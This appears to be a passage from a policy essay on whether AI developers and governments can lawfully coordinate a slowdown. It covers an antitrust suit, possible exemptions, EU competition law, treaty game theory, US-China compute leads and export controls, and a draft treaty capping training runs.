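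Rivals do not need a signed contract to form an illegal agreement. In 1939 the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors after a cinema chain sent them all the same letter, naming every recipient and asking for specific minimum ticket prices, and they imposed those prices. By contrast, Amodei's essay did not specify a speed, and Altman promised outside evaluators but not a slower schedule. OpenAI launched three models that month. The working group may matter more than the replies on social media, but its members could lawfully have discussed safety tests without agreeing on a pace.

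The complaint also cites Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was risky, and Altman's remark that OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption as evidence that they went ahead anyway. The subscribers say they don't object to companies asking for an exemption, but their use of Amodei's request as evidence gives other executives a reason not to ask.

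The subscribers object to what they call a "shortcut", in which companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object if a company decides on its own to slow down for safety. Their position is sound as antitrust law, but it does little to solve the commitment problem. A company is free to hold back alone, which hurts it most, but the law may forbid the joint restraint that would benefit all the companies.

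By 3 October the companies had received the complaint but had not answered it. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' a day later. The court scheduled a first case conference for 23 December. Levine's account records no ruling on whether the alleged agreement existed or whether the four can represent other subscribers.

### Making a slowdown lawful

Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver for conversations would not clearly cover an agreement to slow down. Officials can also promise only that they themselves will not sue, so subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue.

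The Defense Production Act might offer more protection. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies to serve national defence, and companies that follow them gain a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Felstead suggests that researchers examine whether it could be used for AI safety.

*Official guidance* would be quicker than a new law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. These had presumed that some collaborations were lawful, such as those with no more than 20 per cent of the market, but that presumption would not have helped the leading AI developers. In 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into the subject, and several respondents asked them to protect safety work. Felstead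 wants new guidelines to explain when a pause would come under the rule of reason.

A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. The department may say that it does not intend to sue, say that it would, or decline to state its intention. Even a favourable answer describes only what the department intends at present. Guidance and review letters would reassure a company's lawyers, but neither would have prevented the subscribers' suit, because private plaintiffs can bring their own cases.

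*A statute* could bind private plaintiffs too. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that register their project with the government can limit damages to actual losses, which would reduce them from $360 million to $120 million in the invented example. But the act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products, so it probably does not cover a pause. Felstead proposes a narrow exception for pauses that respond to defined dangers, follow a transparent process, last a limited time and remain open to review.

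The Law Reform Institute has drafted a different exemption, modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. It would protect companies that exchange information or assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models, and officials could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead supports the idea. The exemption suits sharing findings better than an agreed slowdown, which requires companies to stop doing something.

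Any exemption would face strong opposition in Congress. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies work together free of antitrust law, because they could use the exemption to stifle competition. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, since the AI industry is already concentrated.

A mandate would make private agreement unnecessary. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop when a model crossed a specified threshold, the companies would be obeying a law rather than conspiring. The government could also enforce the requirement, whereas an antitrust exemption would not guarantee enforcement. Felstead calls a mandate the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

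Competitors can lawfully campaign together for such a mandate. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that the Sherman Act does not forbid joint lobbying, even by railways that wanted laws to hurt the trucking industry. The law therefore treats rivals who jointly request a speed limit very differently from rivals who privately agree to keep one, although both could affect customers in the same way.

### Whether the request is a pretext

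David Sacks accused Amodei and Altman of wanting an exemption so they could form a cartel. The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also objects to leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements" between for-profit companies. Stan notes that the suit does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

The suit shows that the legal danger is real. But an exemption could also be worth money to companies that had no fear of AI, because a joint slowdown would let them spend less on training while charging the same subscriptions. The wording of an exemption would be better evidence of what they want than their essays. A broad exemption for "safety cooperation" would hide a cartel much better than one limited to a specified danger, with published terms, a closing date and an outside supervisor.

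Some people also suspect that companies use antitrust law as an excuse to keep racing. Section 1 does not stop a company from slowing down alone, and Anthropic needed no exemption for its 14-day wait or its six-week delay in November. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had interpreted the company's share-offering documents as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. Antitrust law can reasonably explain why rivals have no binding agreement, but not why a company would refuse to take small steps by itself.

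### The position in Europe

European law makes an agreed slowdown at least as difficult. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that "limit or control" technical development. An agreement that breaks this rule is automatically void, and the European Commission can fine each company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

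The Commission has already applied this to innovation. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission accepted other parts of the carmakers' cooperation, including a common design for the cleaning-fluid tank's filler neck. AI developers could expect a similar distinction between a shared testing method and a shared limit on progress.

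Article 101 allows a restrictive agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A slowdown that included every frontier developer would have difficulty meeting the last condition. The EU's Court of Justice has sometimes accepted restrictions that serve a legitimate public aim, such as professional rules for Dutch lawyers in 2002, but it ruled in 2023 that this reasoning does not protect agreements whose object is to restrict competition.

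The EU has gone further than the United States in imposing common legal duties on AI developers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, so companies need no private agreement to do those things. But the act does not limit how fast they develop models, and an American antitrust exemption for a joint slowdown would not bind the European Commission.

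## Rival states and firms outside the agreement

Even a lawful agreement with good inspectors binds only those who join it. Members can investigate and punish another member that secretly trains a forbidden model, but a country or company that never joined has broken no promise by training one. Such outsiders still benefit from the safety that the members' restraint provides, which economists call *free-riding*.

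A government can stop free-riding at home by passing a law. Amazon did not sign the White House Accord, but Congress could make it follow the same rules as the companies that did. No third party can enforce a treaty on sovereign countries in this way. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from this fact, which means each country must find it worthwhile to join a treaty and to stay in it.

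### Why so few countries join

Barrett calls an agreement stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. As an invented example, suppose 20 countries can each hold back a dangerous technology. Each country that does so loses 10 and gives 4 to every country, including itself.

| Countries that hold back | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 4 |
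| 2 | −2 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 20 | 70 | None left |

An agreement among three countries is stable. If one left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop, and the country that left would get 0 instead of 2. A fourth country would not join, because it gets 12 by staying out and would get only 6 as a member. If all 20 joined, each would gain 70, but any of them could then leave and get 76 from the restraint of the other 19. The three-country agreement produces a total gain of 210 across all 20 countries, compared with 1,400 if all of them joined.

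Higher stakes don't bring in more members. If each country's restraint gave 1.5 to every country instead of 4, seven countries would join, but full cooperation would be worth only 20 to each. When the benefit is large, a few countries gain enough to go ahead by themselves, so the others can rely on them. Barrett concluded that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

AI may differ from this example, because one careless developer could cause a disaster for everyone. If 19 countries hold back and the twentieth races, their restraint may be worth nothing. If the benefits appeared only when all 20 held back, a country that left would destroy the agreement, and its own payoff would fall from 70 to 0. No country would leave unless the lead it gained was worth more than 70. But no country would want to start holding back until all the others had agreed to.

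### Making outsiders pay

A treaty can attract more members by penalising countries that stay out. In the example, a country that joins loses 10 and gains 4 from its own restraint, a net loss of 6, so a penalty of more than 6 on every outsider would bring in all 20 countries.

If the penalty for staying out is lost trade, its size depends on how many members impose it. Suppose each member's trade barriers cost an outsider 0.5. Three members can impose a loss of only 1.5, which is too small to persuade anyone to join. Once 13 countries have joined, the loss is 6.5, and all the others want to join. Getting to 13 is difficult, but a treaty can help by taking effect only once enough countries have signed.

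William Nordhaus tested trade penalties in *Climate Clubs* (2015), using an economic model of 15 regions. Regions that agreed on a minimum carbon price formed a club and charged a uniform tariff on everything they imported from non-members. Without the tariff, only clubs that barely cut emissions were stable. Fairly small tariffs could sustain a large club that cut emissions substantially, although a club with a higher minimum carbon price needed a higher tariff.

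The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used a membership threshold and trade penalties. It could take effect only once at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption, had ratified it. Members then had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them and buying products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. From 1990 the members also paid poorer countries to switch to substitutes. Every country eventually joined, though the payments make it hard to tell how much of this was due to the trade measures.

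*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Members also lose trade when they restrict it with outsiders, so an outsider may doubt that they will carry out the threat. The Montreal Protocol's threat was easier to believe because it covered a narrow group of products and shutting out foreign CFCs protected the members' own manufacturers.

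An AI treaty could likewise reserve advanced chips for its members, since only a few companies, mostly in the United States and countries friendly to it, can design and make them. Most countries would find it hard to do without those chips. China has less to lose by staying out, because the United States already refuses to sell it the best ones. Members could still attract China by offering to lift these export controls if it joined.

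### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Countries might not need penalties if they knew exactly how much restraint would prevent a catastrophe. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten tokens at €0.10 each and then ten more at €1 each, and every token gave €0.05 to everyone in the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 tokens, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

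Most groups that knew the threshold reached it. Knowing only that the loss would be between €10 and €20 made little difference. But when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 tokens, contributions collapsed and catastrophe became almost certain.

The payoffs explain the collapse. If a group has contributed exactly 150 tokens and knows that the threshold is 150, a student who holds back a €1 token saves €1 and loses €15.05. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, holding back one token raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. The student then saves €1 for an expected loss of €0.20, even though holding back costs the group €2 in total.

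By this arithmetic, fear of catastrophe prevents free-riding only if the uncertain range is no wider than about 15 tokens. Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width in a later experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), and found such a dividing line. Groups often avoided catastrophe when the range was narrow but almost never when it was wide.

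AI looks more like the case where the danger threshold is uncertain. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce particularly dangerous capabilities. A treaty can set a precise limit, but a country that goes slightly over it will not expect to cause a disaster, so the treaty still needs penalties.

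The outlook for AI is more hopeful than in the experiment for two reasons. Better tests or a serious accident might narrow the range, and the two leading countries would each bear a large part of any shared loss, whereas each student bore only a tenth.

### RAND's model of the United States and China

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a cautious baseline and accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

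A country that accelerates alone raises its own chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain from this is greater than the cost:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.1, so that the gain from accelerating alone is 32. Two cautious countries expect 60 each. If c is 20, a country gets 72 by accelerating alone, so it has a reason to abandon caution. If c is 50, it gets only 42, and mutual caution is an equilibrium.

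Because of Tan's cancellation effect, mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, however large c is. Evidence that AI is more dangerous than governments had thought could therefore make a treaty possible, but governments would still have to negotiate it.

Sharing the benefits of AGI would also help. If the country that came second got 60 instead of 20, the gain from accelerating alone would fall to 16, and a c of 20 would be enough to make mutual caution stable. But the countries would have to believe that the winner would still share after winning, which is the problem of shifting power.

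In another version of the model, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. If c is 20, a country that breaks an agreement gains 12 if AGI arrives before its rival can respond. Otherwise the rival accelerates too, and each can expect 40 instead of 60. Leaving aside what the countries earn from AI in the meantime, a country can expect to lose by breaking the agreement if the chance that AGI arrives in any one round is below 62.5 per cent.

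That generous limit depends on the model's assumptions that accelerating does not bring AGI sooner and that a country that gets ahead in one round does not stay ahead in the next. If breaching the agreement could give a country a lasting lead, the threat of retaliation would be much weaker.

### How long a lead lasts

The model also treats the two countries as equals, whereas much of the American debate is about how far ahead the United States is. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argued in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He feared that a country that overtook them could dominate them militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself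 down.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the US lead in research at a few months. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone.

Even a three-month lead can sustain a long slowdown if it is mild. In the earlier example, Anthropic's 14-day wait slowed progress by about 8 per cent. If every American developer observed the same wait and China kept its pace, the lead would last about three years. A 60-day wait would use up the lead in nine months, and a 90-day wait in six.

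If American laboratories slowed down, their lead over Chinese developers would last longer if those developers depended on American models. *America First* suggests, while acknowledging that the idea is speculative, that coordination among American laboratories might slow the frontier and still preserve their lead, because foreign releases may build on what American models have made public. If halving American speed also cut Chinese speed by a quarter, a three-month lead would last a year instead of six months.

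Parrack argues that the important lead is in computing power, where the United States has about nine times as much as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. On these figures, speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. The American laboratory could match its rival's speed with 29 per cent of its chips and use the rest for safety and for customers.

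This argument is weaker if China pools its chips and American companies do not. If four American laboratories split the nine-to-one advantage equally, each would have 2.25 times China's total and work about 1.5 times as fast, which would still leave room to slow down, but less than if they pooled their chips.

Parrack adds that a slower pace may set companies back less than it seems to, because haste has already led to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. It would also give companies time to protect their models from spies, since a research lead is worth little if a rival can steal it.

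### Export controls

The United States can also lengthen its lead by slowing China down. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says democracies lead in computing power partly because of American policy and should not make it easier for China to catch up. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips, which they had been renting in overseas data centres. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help protect America's lead.

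Chinese companies can still buy some American chips. The most advanced is Nvidia's second-tier H200, which sellers need a licence to supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies. Under the lenient policy, Chinese firms could rent American chips through large American cloud companies. The strict policy would enforce the limits on renting and smuggling and stop H200 sales.

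| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls widen the gap in every column. But opponents of tighter controls, including Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang, argue that such controls would push China to become self-sufficient sooner. If strict controls turned slow growth into quick growth, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Strict controls would still give the United States a much larger advantage in 2027, which matters most to people who expect AI development to be automated soon.

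### Whether slowing gives up the frontier

Critics of pacing think the United States should use its lead to stay ahead rather than slow down. Leavy (2026) takes this view in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and Bessent calls a technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks. The argument is strong against a long halt by the United States alone, but weaker against a delay that uses up only part of the lead, especially if developers use the time to improve security.

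Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a small lead in models would let either country dominate the other. Building drones, for example, takes minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers as well as a good model. The country with the better model may have fewer of these resources, or may lose its lead when the next model is released.

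Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which suggested that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Controls that make it easier for the United States to slow down could therefore make China less willing to wait.

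Controls also give the United States something to bargain with. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. For this to work, China has to believe that the United States would tighten its controls if talks failed and relax them if talks succeeded. Americans who value the controls as a way to stay ahead will resist giving them up.

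In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said that this had "nothing to do with competition", so it is not evidence that either country would accept a limit on how fast it develops AI.

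### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement that would go much further. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until it could be built safely, which could take decades. The draft limits the number of calculations in a training run.

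| Calculations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Unrestricted |

The upper limit is low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many calculations as the limit allows. People could keep using existing models. Because better algorithms could produce more capable models within the limit, the draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.

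To enforce these rules, the coalition's police and intelligence agencies would look for chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in those facilities. The United States and China could also use their intelligence services to check on each other.

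Scher and colleagues propose offering reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and imposing economic sanctions if that is not enough. They expect that a determined coalition could suppress AI development elsewhere until it posed no threat. Without such enforcement, they estimate that an agreement between the United States and China would delay superintelligence only until the next country caught up, probably within a couple of years.

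The draft therefore deals with participation as well as cheating, as Barrett recommends, but its penalties work best on smaller countries. Nobody could easily force the United States or China to join, so each would have to believe that the danger outweighed the chance of winning. The United States would also have to give up its lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks. They acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

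### What arms control suggests

Countries have sometimes agreed to limit weapons they were racing to build. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped their fleets of battleships and largely stopped building new ones for ten years. Japan accepted a limit of three-fifths of the tonnage allowed to the United States and to Britain, which in return agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

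The treaty shows that a country may accept second place if it gets something in exchange, at least for a time. Japan came to resent the ratio, gave notice in 1934 and was free of the limits from the end of 1936. Compliance was fairly easy to check because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. But the navies began to compete in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit.

The Biological Weapons Convention had wider membership but no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. A government can hide a laboratory much more easily than a battleship,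 and the same research can produce vaccines or weapons.

Inspections could have made the breach harder to hide, but governments often have reasons to refuse them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections must reveal enough to prove that a country is complying without endangering its security. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to each of two countries. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy them would expose secrets worth 12, while lighter ones would expose secrets worth 4 but miss too many violations. The countries then reach no agreement, although both want one. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' rivalry between the world wars and in the Cold War.

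Inspections would expose fewer company secrets if an AI treaty limited only chips, which inspectors can count without learning how a company trains its models. Limits on research would be harder to verify, as with the Biological Weapons Convention, because a small team can do important work on algorithms out of sight, and checking could require inspecting whole labs. A treaty on chips alone would be easier to negotiate, but it would leave countries free to compete in algorithms, much as navies turned to building cruisers after the Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships.
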